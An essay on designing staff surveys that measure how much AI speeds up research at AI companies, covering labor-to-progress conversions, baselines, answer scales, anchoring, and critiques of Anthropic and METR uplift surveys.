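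Anthropic then argued that productivity gains on individual tasks do not carry over one-for-one into research progress, partly because staff need compute to test promising ideas at scale. Using its "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output", which it did not state, it estimated an overall progress multiplier below 2x. It said that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed.

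The first claim is consistent with Greenblatt's central assumptions, under which 4x labor gives a 1.76x overall speedup, also below 2x. The second is hard to reconcile with his estimates. He estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress takes about 5x serial labor, and he understands that the figure is about 8x in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 40x, his formula gives an overall speedup of 5.4x, though he doesn't trust the formula that far out. Greenblatt concluded that Anthropic might be making decisions with an unpublished model that is much less cautious than the public ones. If so, he wrote, it should publish the model or let an outside party review it.

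Readers can work backwards to what Anthropic may have assumed. If 40x labor exactly doubles overall progress, and software provides two thirds of progress, then under Cobb-Douglas a is about 0.25, which is below the lowest value Greenblatt considers plausible. With that elasticity, the observed 4x gives an overall speedup of only about 1.27x. But a tight compute bottleneck would also fit Anthropic's statements. With σ at 0.5 and a at about 0.62, doubling progress still takes 40x labor, but the observed 4x already gives 1.57x. A company at 1.57x is in a very different position from one at 1.27x, and readers cannot tell from the system card which speedup Anthropic believed it had.

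Greenblatt also offered a more charitable reading: the 4x may have been an impression that did not correspond to any well-defined kind of uplift, and Anthropic meant only that the survey result would have to reach 40x before progress doubled. He found that reasonable but thought the company should say so. His own guess of 1.55x converts to about 1.18x overall. On that reading, most of the gap between 4x and the true effect on progress comes from the survey, and the elasticity matters much less. Kwa suspects that Anthropic's estimate is lower than his mainly because the two measure different quantities, but says he cannot criticize a method that is not public.

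Another of Anthropic's four reasons was that even if earlier, weaker models had caused the faster trend, this would not implicate Mythos Preview. Greenblatt called this backwards, because if weaker models already speed up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

In September METR raised a doubt about the 4x itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 quotes METR as suspecting that staff may have overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview. METR stressed that it had not set out to assess Anthropic's methods for calculating uplift or progress multipliers. It expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had, but gave no numerical estimate. METR (2026) worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its findings, which Anthropic could then review and edit. Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling due to AI. By then it based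 this conclusion on its capability index and on internal measures of acceleration, many of them redacted from its public reports.

The evidence from November fits poorly with the claim that doubling overall progress takes a 40x labor speedup. In its independent assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, while staff informally reported a labor gain of about 12x. METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 refers readers to that assessment for the broader picture because it drew on much more internal information (METR, 2026). If doubling overall progress takes 12x labor, a is about 0.37 when software provides two thirds of progress and about 0.44 when it provides half. Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain also suggests that a doubling needs less than 40x. If a is 0.5 and software provides half of progress, a doubling needs 9x.

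This evidence is rough. More chips and staff may have contributed to the faster pace. If so, AI alone less than doubled the pace, and the true elasticity is lower. The 12x may also be too high, as METR suspects of the 4x, which would make the true elasticity higher. Still, only large errors would bring the estimate back to 0.25.

### Who should do the conversion

A survey designer can ask respondents directly about overall progress, with a question such as "How many times faster are your company's models improving because of AI?" Or the designer can ask only about labor and convert the answers into a speedup of overall progress, stating the values used for a, σ and w.

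The direct question has some advantages. Researchers at an AI company know things that a two-input formula leaves out, such as how long experiments wait in the queue and whether AI has helped them choose experiments that waste less compute. They may also know that AI assistants now run on chips that used to run experiments, which makes C less than 1. (If the assistants take a tenth of the experiment compute, Greenblatt's 2.14x falls to about 2.04x.) The direct answer is also in the same units as a threshold like Anthropic's, so people can compare the two without first agreeing on exponents. Greenblatt says he is uncertain about the exponents, and moving a from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the result more than halving the survey answer does, so a converted figure with two decimal places can look much more reliable than the guesses behind it.

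However, people who convert in their heads also use an elasticity, which they don't report. Suppose two colleagues agree that AI is worth 4x labor, but one answers 1.3x for overall progress and the other answers 2.1x. They disagree about how much compute matters, but the survey will record a disagreement about AI, and averaging the answers won't reveal the difference. Many respondents also don't know what drives overall progress. An engineer who maintains the training code may have little idea how much of last year's progress came from larger training runs. Some respondents will skip the conversion and report their own productivity, and the survey designer won't be able to tell.

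An open conversion would have helped in the Mythos Preview dispute. Anthropic published the survey result and a bound on the final answer but not the step between them, so critics had to guess whether they disagreed with the company about its staff, its elasticity or its definition of uplift. If Anthropic had published the elasticity, anyone could have tried a different one and seen how much it mattered. An open conversion can also be redone if better evidence about the elasticity, a, appears later. Old answers about labor can be reused, whereas old answers about overall progress include an unknown elasticity that can't be separated out.

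For most surveys it is therefore better to ask staff only about labor. The designer should publish the labor figure first, then each assumption used to convert it to overall progress, then the resulting range. For example, with a serial multiplier of 2x and software providing two thirds of progress, the overall figure is 1.15x if a is 0.3 and 1.42x if a is 0.7, so the company is well short of a doubling under any of these assumptions. With a multiplier of 4x, the range is 1.34x to 2.09x, and the survey cannot determine whether overall progress has doubled.

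The designer can still make use of what insiders know about compute, by asking a few of them about it separately. The people to ask are those who decide how the company divides its chips between projects. Three questions cover most of what the formulas need:

- If everyone here worked twice as fast, with the same compute for experiments, how many times faster would your methods improve?
- What if everyone worked ten times as fast?
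- What if staff worked at their present speed but had twice the compute for experiments?

An answer of 1.4x to the first question implies an elasticity of about 0.49, because 2^0.49 is about 1.4. Cobb-Douglas then predicts about 3.1x for the tenfold case. A respondent who instead answers 2x for that case is describing a bottleneck close to Amdahl's law, and the designer should convert their answers with a σ below 1. The question about compute helps check whether Cobb-Douglas fits the respondent's view of how research works. If it does, the elasticities to labor and compute should add up to about one, and a sum far from one means it doesn't fit.

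These respondents know today's laboratory, where AI already does much of the work, so they will tend to report today's elasticity. If σ is well below 1, today's elasticity is lower than the one that applies to the whole speedup since before AI. There will also be few respondents, and they will be guessing about situations none of them has seen. Their answers can narrow the range for a, but probably not to a single value.

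If the survey design doesn't specify how to convert a labor speedup into a speedup of overall progress, the company can choose an elasticity that puts a 4x answer above or below a doubling of overall progress. The designer should therefore fix the range of elasticities before seeing any answers.

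## Choosing the baseline

Two colleagues can agree on which speedup to estimate and still give different answers if one imagines having no AI and the other imagines having last year's AI. Surveys use four kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | The comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Work today without any AI tools | METR's survey of 349 technical workers |
| AI from before a stated year | Work today with only the tools that existed then | The AI Futures Project's survey of late 2024 |
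| The previous model | Work today with the model that the newest one replaced | METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 |
| An earlier period | Work as it actually was then | Kwa's comparison of code merged in 2026 with 2021–2024 |

A comparison with an earlier period, such as one's own work a year ago, includes the effects of everything else that has changed since. If better AI makes someone 1.25 times as productive as last year and a year's experience makes them 1.2 times as productive, they produce 1.5 times as much. They would be right to answer "1.5x", but AI accounts for only about half of that gain.

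### Converting between baselines

Multipliers convert by division:

multiplier over old AI = multiplier over no AI / multiplier that the old AI gives over no AI

If today's AI speeds up research 1.30x relative to no AI, and 2023's AI sped it up 1.04x, then today's AI gives a speedup of 1.30/1.04 = 1.25x relative to 2023's AI. Subtracting the percentage gains (30% − 4% = 26%) comes close only because the gains are small. If the speedups were 4x for today's AI and 2x for an older model, subtracting the gains (300% − 100% = 200%) would give 3x, but the correct answer is 4/2 = 2x.

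Both multipliers have to measure the same quantity. Strictly, the 1.04x should also be the speedup that 2023's AI would give the company today. That may differ from the speedup it gave in 2023, because people have since learned to use AI better and have built tools that an older model might not be able to use.

To find how much a new model speeds up overall progress compared with an older one, the designer should convert each model's labor speedup over no AI to an overall speedup, then divide. Suppose the new model gives a 4x labor speedup over no AI and the older model gives 2x. On Greenblatt's central assumptions, overall progress is 1.76 times as fast with the new model and 1.31 times as fast with the older one, so the new model gives a speedup of 1.76/1.31, or about 1.35x, over the older one. Putting the 2x labor speedup between the two models straight into the formula gives 1.31x, which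 is too low because the older model had already raised the share of progress that comes from better methods.

### Three baselines in one forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, ended up with three different baselines that readers could mistake for the same number. In late 2024 it surveyed four frontier AI researchers, with an optional question about the current "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress" due to AI for the whole company, not just the respondent. The group reported a median of 1.15x. One of its forecasters later listed five answers, given between November 2024 and March 2025: 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest came from a former frontier researcher, and the median of the five is 1.2x.

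The form told respondents to imagine having no AI from after 2022. The forecaster believed that the baseline for the speedups on the *AI 2027* website excluded only AI from after 2023. The group's timelines models apparently also allowed AI from 2024 in the baseline. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it counted toward the speedup on the form but was part of the baseline on the website. If the baseline included AI from 2024, a respondent in late 2024 would have lost no AI, and the right answer would have been 1x, or no speedup.

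The website's estimate for December 2024 was only 1.05x. The difference in baselines would fully explain the gap from 1.2x only if 2023's AI already sped up research by 1.14x, but the forecaster thought 2023's AI had not been particularly useful.

A reader who thought the group was underestimating the speedup asked why it didn't use "no AI" as the baseline. The forecaster answered that people last worked without AI longer ago, which made the comparison harder. A baseline close to the present seemed easiest for thinking about future speedups, and it also suited the group's forecasting models slightly better. The reader thought "no AI" was cleaner than asking people to remember how good old models were. The reader had also assumed the website's figures were relative to no AI, and bet that most people would too. The label "from a baseline of 2022/3 AI" would have prevented this misreading, but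 the forecaster doubted that many people were confused in a way that mattered.

The two then misunderstood each other about the baseline. While preparing a new version of the form, the reader took the forecaster's "feel free to make that change" as agreement to use no AI at all as the baseline, but the forecaster had wanted the form to say 2023.

METR's data suggest that people can picture working without AI more easily than working with 2023's models. Its respondents averaged 12 years of programming and 19 months of programming with AI. Someone with that history started using AI around August 2024, so they remember about a decade of work without it and have never programmed with 2023's models.

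The case for a recent baseline gets stronger as AI improves, because more staff will never have done the job unaided and large multipliers are hard to judge. A gain of 12x, which Anthropic's staff informally reported this autumn, means that a month's work would have taken a year without AI. People can probably judge more easily how much slower they would be with the previous model. But multiplying such answers across successive models to estimate the total gain over no AI compounds their errors. If respondents overstate each of five steps by 10%, the product is 61% too high.

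"No AI" is the better baseline for a published figure as long as most respondents can still remember working that way. Readers will assume it anyway, and it stays the same from one survey to the next. A company that needs a recent baseline for a forecasting model can add a question about the previous AI model. It should print the baseline next to every number.

### Losing AI and never having had it

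"Without AI" can mean losing it tomorrow or never having had it. These differ because staff have built habits and tools around AI, and may be maintaining code that no person has read closely. Suppose a researcher who lost AI tomorrow would deliver 40% of the value they deliver now in the first month, and 60% once they had adjusted. If their company had never had AI, it would have kept its code easier for people to maintain, and the researcher would deliver 65%. The same AI then multiplies the value of their work by 2.5, 1.67 or 1.54, depending on the baseline.

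Published questions rarely specify how long respondents should imagine having been without AI. Redwood Research's definition of a serial labor multiplier, for example, specifies that employees get "zero AI assistance", but not for how long they have gone without it. In METR's survey, the months question was about last month's work "if you had not had access to AI", while the fraction question was about losing the tools people have now. Sudden loss should produce the larger multiplier because it disrupts work, but the fraction question produced the smallest. Either respondents did not think about the disruption, or something else outweighed it, such as their plan to do the most valuable work first.

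METR has suggested that a future survey actually take away some respondents' AI tools for a month, so that people think harder about what they would accept in exchange. Their output that month would show the effect of suddenly losing AI, which is probably larger than the effect for people who have had time to adjust to working without it.

For a whole company, the baseline also depends on the state of research because, as Cotra points out, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company that had never had AI would have worse models today but easier improvements left to find. If the same company had used AI and lost it tomorrow, it would face the harder problems that AI helped it reach. Its pace would drop further than if it had never had AI, so the multiplier would look larger.

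A workable baseline is to ask respondents to imagine the company as it is, but without AI, after everyone has had a few months to get used to working without it. The adjustment period excludes the disruption of the first few weeks, which shouldn't count because forecasters want to know what AI contributes month after month. Asking respondents to imagine that AI had never existed would go too far, because they would have to invent several years of alternative history.

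### The same year without AI, or the past trend

Some respondents will take "How much has AI sped us up?" to mean "How much faster is progress than it used to be?" The two are related as follows:

speedup over the past trend = speedup over the same year without AI × (this year's pace without AI / past pace)

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. Ideas have become harder to find, so the models would gain only 7 points this year without AI, but with AI they gain 10.5. Progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, but only 1.05 times as fast as it used to be. An employee who answers "1.5x" and an analyst who sees almost no change in the trend are both right, because they are using different baselines.

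Anthropic used both comparisons in an August 2026 report. The company said that AI made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But the report's threshold was a comparison with the past, a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. On Anthropic's capability index, its Opus models were still on the old trend line and Mythos was several months ahead of it.

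Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile a nearly unchanged trend with a large speedup. He considered that progress might be getting harder, but thought this explanation was a stretch. Under the formula, if AI had nearly doubled the pace while the index stayed on its old trend line, the pace without AI would have had to fall to little more than half its former level, even though Anthropic's staff and compute were growing. A multiplier of 1.2x or 1.3x would require a much smaller decline. The old trend may also include some speedup from earlier AI, which would make AI's full effect harder to see.

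The choice of past period matters as much as the choice of old AI. Writers have given different baselines for METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. Mowshowitz gives March 2024 to October 2025, and Cotra gives the twelve months before October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write that the company is working around twice as quickly as "a year ago". Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when they include other companies' models.

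Data from the research group Epoch AI show how much the baseline period can matter. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. For models without this kind of reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. A company gaining 21 points a year would be 1.5 times as fast as the first trend and 3.5 times as fast as the second.

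A doubling of pace since an earlier period, even if reliably measured, can include gains that did not come from AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, then the pace would have risen by 20% without the improvement in AI since the earlier period, so that improvement made progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. That figure is relative to the AI of 2024 and 2025, which already helped somewhat. If that AI had made overall progress 1.1 times as fast, the effect compared with no AI would be 1.83x.

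Even a weak AI in the baseline can matter when the measured speedup is close to a threshold such as 2x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. If the baseline period for such a figure had included AI that gave a 1.02x speedup, the speedup relative to no AI would be 2.01x.

People also mix up the two comparisons in conversation. The reader who questioned the AI Futures Project's estimate knew of a frontier researcher who credited AI with most of a roughly twofold speedup. The researcher was explaining why the length of tasks that AI can complete had begun doubling about every four months, after years of doubling every seven. The forecaster thought reasoning models explained most of that change. The reader agreed that the researcher would have to answer the exact survey question before anyone could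 add the 2x to the results. Surveys should therefore ask only about the same year without AI, and people with the company's data should assess the past trend.

### Remembered and recorded speedups

METR's respondents recalled a median of 1.3x for March 2025, compared with 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. Dividing these figures suggests that AI became 1.54 times as useful in one year, and that respondents expected it to become only 1.25 times as useful over the next. It is better to divide each respondent's answers before taking the median, because a ratio of two medians can differ from the median ratio. Dividing also cancels some errors, so someone who overstates both years by 20% still gets the growth between them right.

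The 1.3x agrees fairly well with answers people gave at the time. In METR's experiment around March 2025, developers perceived a speedup of about 32%. METR thinks this is comparable with a gain in value, because the developers did not seem to change their tasks. Anthropic's staff reported 1.5x in August 2025, close to the roughly 1.56x that steady growth between METR's figures for March 2025 and March 2026 would give for that month. With Greenblatt's exponent, a 1.3x labor speedup makes methods improve 1.16 times as fast, which fits the 1.15x to 1.2x that the AI Futures Project's respondents gave.

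These are different groups of people, though, so none of this tests whether an individual remembers correctly. Even if someone's recollection matches their earlier self-report, both could be wrong, as the developers in METR's experiment greatly overestimated AI's effect.

Respondents may also infer their past answers from their present one. They know that AI has improved, so anyone who answers 2x for today will choose a lower number for last year, whether or not they remember it. METR assumed that estimates would rise over time, so its data checks flagged a fall from one year to the next as a possible sign of careless answering. Such falls were among the most common flags. Someone who had moved to a job where AI helps less could honestly report a fall, though a fall alone was usually not enough to exclude a respondent.

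Surveys can avoid relying on memory by recording answers now and asking the same people again later. METR has said it wants to do this, which would also show whether people who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 report that figure when the month comes. A company that surveys its staff every six months can divide this round's answers by the last round's, so it never needs to ask them about the past. If it has no earlier round, it should label recalled figures as such and leave them out of any chart of answers recorded at the time.

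### Wording the baseline

Besides naming the tools and the time to adjust, the wording has to cover who loses AI. If only the respondent does, colleagues with AI can still write their code, and the loss looks small. For a company-wide figure, everyone has to lose it. The wording should also leave in place the AI that generates or grades training data. This sentence can go directly before the months question:

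"Imagine that for the past six months nobody at your company had chatbots, coding assistants or AI agents to help with their work, but that the staff, the computing power and the AI used inside model training were the same as they are now."

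## Writing the question and the answer scale

A few words in the question or the list of answers can still mislead respondents who have the right quantity and baseline in mind. Anthropic has released one staff questionnaire in full, and METR has described the flaws in another.

### What a list of bands hides

In August 2025, Anthropic asked its engineers and researchers how Claude affected their productivity. They could answer that they got less done than before, that there was no significant change, or that they got more done in the same time. The survey divided gains into bands of 20 percentage points, from 0–20% to 80–100%, with another band for anything over 100%. Anthropic (2025) reported an average gain of 50%, up from the 20% that respondents recalled for a year earlier. Fourteen percent of respondents chose the top band.

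Someone in the top band may have become 2.1 times as productive, or ten times. Anthropic does not explain how it averaged the bands. Analysts usually count everyone in a band at its midpoint, so that 40–60% becomes 50%, but a band with no upper end has no midpoint, so the analyst has to choose a value. If Anthropic counted everyone in the top band at 100%, the lowest possible figure, but those people gained 200% on average, the overall mean would be 64% instead of 50%. If they gained 300%, it would be 78%. The true average could therefore be almost 1.8x instead of the published 1.5x, even if every respondent answered correctly.

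The median avoids this problem as long as fewer than half of the respondents choose the top band. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median was about 4x, or 300% more, so at least half of the respondents would have chosen the top band on the 2025 form.

The form had smaller faults too. Neighboring bands shared an edge, so someone who estimated a 20% gain, a likely answer because it is a round number, could tick either of two boxes. A gain of 5% fit both "no significant change" and the lowest band. The word "before" in the first option could have led people to compare their work with their own past work rather than with the same work done without AI.

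Letting respondents type a number in a blank box avoids most of these problems. If a company needs bands, perhaps because exact answers would identify people, each band should cover a similar ratio: below 1x, 1x to 1.25x, 1.25x to 1.5x, 1.5x to 2x, 2x to 3x, 3x to 5x, 5x to 10x, and above 10x. The form should specify which band includes each boundary value.

### Time, output and new work

Anthropic also asked about time and output separately. For each of eleven task types, such as debugging or writing tests, people rated how Claude changed the time they spent and how much they produced, on a five-step scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". In almost every category, they reported a small decrease in time and a larger increase in output.

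If someone spends 10% less of the week on debugging and fixes 40% more bugs, their output per hour has risen by a factor of 1.4/0.9, or about 1.56. A question about time alone would miss most of that gain. Nobody can do this calculation with Anthropic's answers, because "slight decrease" is not a number. It is also unclear whether respondents were rating total output or output per hour, since one of the form's examples of volume was "plots made per unit of time". If they were rating output per hour, dividing it by time spent would count the time saving twice.

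The two scales also ran in opposite directions. The leftmost column meant *more* productive in the question about time and *less* productive in the question about output, as a note above each table explained. Anthropic found that the answers about time clustered at both ends, with some people reporting that they spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude. Some of these reports are surely accurate, because people explained that they had to clean up Claude's code or that they persisted with tasks they would once have abandoned. But respondents who missed the note would have produced the same pattern.

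Respondents estimated that, on average, nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude in about 59% of their work, this new work made up roughly 16% of the total. The productivity answers seem to imply a larger share. If people produce 1.5 times as much in the same time, a third of their output would not have fitted into that time without AI.

Both answers can be right, because a colleague might have done some of the work, or the same person might have done it months later. The question had no deadline. If it had asked what would not have been done *by now*, designers could have used it to check the productivity answers. The answers still show how much of the extra output may be Cadillac tasks, such as dashboards.

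### How a form can suggest its own answer

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. None of them believed it could, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

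METR obtained the questions and assessed them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each saw a 40% chance or a one-in-a-thousand chance, and Anthropic could have published the same summary in either case. METR rated this a significant issue. It seems decisive, because an upper limit of 50% cannot show that a risk is very low.

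METR also objected to the survey's framing. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its first line called it "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", a risk level at which Anthropic would need stronger safeguards. METR thought this could plausibly make staff somewhat more likely to rule ASL-4 out. The crucial question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

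METR called the framing a minor issue and did not think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, since an employee who worries about AI risk could lean the other way after reading the first line. In either case, the answer partly reflects what the employee wants the company to decide. People's existing beliefs about a survey's subject may also affect their answers. In METR's survey, its staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup, and METR (2026) suspects they were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

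METR recommended these changes:

- Add an answer close to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage.
- Use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule something out.
- Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.

METR suggested two remedies for the scale: letting people enter any percentage, or adding a box for chances below 1%. The first is better because the second would still leave 2% and 49% in the same box. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use. It also doubted that staff are well calibrated on such questions, and no change to the form would fix that.

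### Percentages and multipliers

Many people find it natural to say how much time AI saves them. The survey designer then converts the answer:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of time saved)

Small errors in the time saved turn into large errors in the multiplier when the saving is large.

| Time saved | Multiplier | If the true saving is 5 points lower | If it is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.8x | 2.2x |
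| 80% | 5x | 4x | 6.7x |
| 90% | 10x | 6.7x | 20x |

Hardly anyone can tell whether AI saves them 85% or 90% of the time on a task, yet the difference is between a 6.7x and a 10x speedup.

Percentage gains are easy to mix up with percentage savings. "50% more done in the same time" is 1.5x, while "the same work in 50% less time" is 2x. The mean gain of 152% among the 16 staff is 2.52x, not 1.52x. Comparing two gains is harder still. Anthropic's summary of its 2025 survey describes the 50% productivity boost as "a 2-3x increase" on the year before. The boost grew that much, from 20% to 50%, but productivity rose from 1.2x to 1.5x, an increase of 25%.

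Psychologists call this kind of mistake *time-saving bias*. People tend to underestimate the time saved by speeding up something slow and overestimate the time saved by speeding up something fast. Svenson (2011), in *Biased decisions concerning productivity increase options*, found that the bias distorts decisions about factories. In one experiment, participants preferred raising a production line from 50 to 120 units an hour over raising one from 30 to 60. For an order of 600 units, the first change saves 7 hours and the second saves 10.

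The errors can be large. In *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014) gave 29 psychology students ten problems about two production lines to solve without calculators. In one problem, line A improves from 40 to 60 units per month of labor, line B starts at 80, and the students had to say how fast line B must become to save as much labor as line A. The right answer is 240, but the average answer was 107. Most students either added the same 20 units, which gives 100, or increased the speed by the same ratio, which gives 120.

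A similar mistake could distort a survey about AI. On a ten-hour task, going from no speedup to 2x saves five hours, while going from 5x to 10x saves one. Someone who already works quickly with AI may therefore overestimate the time a new model saves. Someone whose tasks now take half as long may tick "40–60% more done", when the correct answer is 100% more.

*Pace yourself* (Peer and Gamliel, 2013) tested a remedy. Participants answered questions about driving, and half of them saw a speedometer that also showed the minutes needed to cover ten miles (or ten kilometers) at each speed. In the first experiment, with 91 American drivers, one set of problems concerned the time saved by speeding up from 20 miles an hour. Among the answers that could distinguish between ways of reasoning, 20% were correct with the ordinary speedometer and 58% with the added minutes. The share that fitted the assumption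 that every extra mile an hour saves the same amount of time was 30% with the ordinary speedometer and about 11% with the added minutes. The minutes also helped in a third experiment, with 112 Israeli students.

The participants calculated with speeds that the experimenters gave them, and none had to judge their own work, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how far off a staff survey is. They are still a good reason to let people answer in hours or months and have the analyst do the division. METR's months question works this way.

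Asking how long a piece of work takes can bias estimates differently from asking how much work fits into a given time. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen compared the two questions in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, and Fradera (2011) summarizes the results in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*. Students estimated either the time needed to read 2 or 32 pages, or the amount they could read in 3 or 48 minutes. Their time estimates implied faster reading for the longer text, while their amount estimates implied slower reading over the longer period. In both cases, people seem to underestimate large quantities and overestimate small ones.

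A company that repeats a survey should ask about the same period in every round. If it asks about "last week" in one round and "last month" in the next, the answers could change only because of the wording. When 94 IT professionals estimated how much a developer on a real software project would deliver in 20 hours or in 100, their estimates implied higher productivity for the shorter period. When they instead estimated how long a task would take, the size of the task made no difference to the implied speed.

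### Numbers that pull answers towards them

When people are unsure of a number, their estimates move towards any number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. In the classic 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

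A survey can anchor respondents' answers without its designer noticing. The anchor can be a phrase like "for example, 3x", a slider that starts at 2x, or an earlier question. Respondents usually give a larger number for speed uplift than for value uplift, so a designer who wants both should ask about value first.

Adding a low anchor to offset a known tendency to exaggerate is a bad idea because it could overcorrect. Science Norway quotes a researcher named Løhre on a similar problem in project planning, where people usually underestimate how long work will take. Løhre warns that a high anchor can push their estimates too far the other way.

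The answer options can also act as a hint. *Response scales* (1985), by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, reports two experiments in which 132 adults and 79 employees said how much television they watched each day. Some people answered in their own words, some chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the rest chose from a list that began with "up to two and a half hours" (design described in Schwarz 1987). In the first experiment, 16% of people with the low list reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of people with the high list.

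Schwarz (1991) explains that people take the list as information about what is usual and place themselves relative to others. Someone who thinks they are an average viewer picks an answer near the middle.

Anthropic's 2025 average of 50% is close to the middle of its list, where people who had little idea would answer under this theory. Staff were not simply choosing the middle, though, because their average for a year earlier, on the same list, was 20%. Anthropic could measure the effect by giving a random half of its staff bands that extend to 10x. If many more people in that half reported gains above 100%, the difference would be due to the list.

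The most reliable way to find out how much wording matters is to randomly assign respondents different wordings. The research group AI Impacts did this in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). It asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates should have been close together, because an occupation consists of tasks.

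Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but the questions differed in more than one word. Respondents asked about all occupations had first considered four specific occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made full automation seem further away. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

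In a cleaner comparison from the survey, half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and gave the number of years until each. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability for each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't prevent the effect. A company may likewise get different results if it asks staff for the chance that AI has doubled the pace of research than if it asks for their median estimate of the speedup.

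Showing two items side by side also changes answers. In *When two wrongs make a right*, Gamliel and Pe'er (2021) report that people are less sensitive to the size of an increase when they judge it alone than when they can compare it with another. A survey that asks about this year's and last year's AI together may therefore show a larger difference between them than two surveys a year apart would.

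### Rewriting a question

This invented question combines several of the faults above: "To help us rule out a doubling in the pace of research, please tell us how much more productive Claude makes you: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–100%, or over 100%."

1. **Remove the purpose.** The invitation can say that the survey is about how AI affects technical work, and who will see the answers. The doubling should not appear anywhere, because it tells people which result matters and gives them 2x as an anchor.
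2. **Define "productive".** Some people will think of lines of code and others of results. "The value to your team of the work you delivered last month" names both a quantity and a period.
3. **Add the baseline.** "Claude makes you" leaves open whether the respondent may switch to another company's model. The baseline sentence about six months without AI rules this out.
4. **Ask for time.** The months question does this.
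5. **Replace the bands with a blank box.** The instructions should allow answers below one, which the original list left out.

The result reads:

> Imagine that for the past six months your company had the same staff, computing power and AI used inside model training as it does now, but nobody had chatbots, coding assistants or AI agents to help with their work. Think of everything you delivered last month. Without these tools, and free to choose different tasks, how many months would you have needed to deliver work of equal value to your team? Enter any number, including decimals. Enter 1 if these tools made no difference, and less than 1 if you would have been faster without them.

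The new version is more than three times as long as the old one, and some people will skim it. It therefore needs a comprehension check, a short problem with a known answer that respondents solve first. The check should target the likeliest misunderstanding, which is answering about speed:

> A translator used AI to make an index for a book. It took her 1 hour and would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI she would not have made it, and her team values it as much as 1 hour of her usual work. How many hours of usual work would she have needed to deliver equal value?

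The correct answer is 1, and anyone who enters 40 should see an explanation before going on. The numbers in the example could anchor respondents' answers to the main question. The designer can check for this by showing half of the respondents a version with 10 hours instead of 40 and comparing how the two halves answer the main question.

After the main question, the form should repeat the answer in words: "You would have needed two and a half months to match last month's work. Is that right?" Respondents who meant 2.5 but typed 25 or 0.4 can then correct the mistake.

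Anthropic's survey of 16 staff shows why such checks should come first. Five people gave answers suggesting that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Some of them also gave answers that Anthropic found hard to reconcile with this, such as a very low estimate of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. A check at the start would also have caught misunderstandings among the other eleven. Such confusion is common even with simpler questions. In each of their experiments, Peer and Gamliel excluded between 13% and 28% of participants for impossible answers, such as a trip taking longer at 50 miles an hour than at 30.

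Before sending the survey out, the designer should try it on five or six employees who will not take part in it, and ask them to think aloud as they answer. The interviewer listens without explaining the question. Schwarz (1990) divides answering into understanding the question, recalling information, computing an answer and reporting it, and each step can go wrong in a way that an interviewer can hear:

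- **Understanding:** "So I'd just use a different chatbot."
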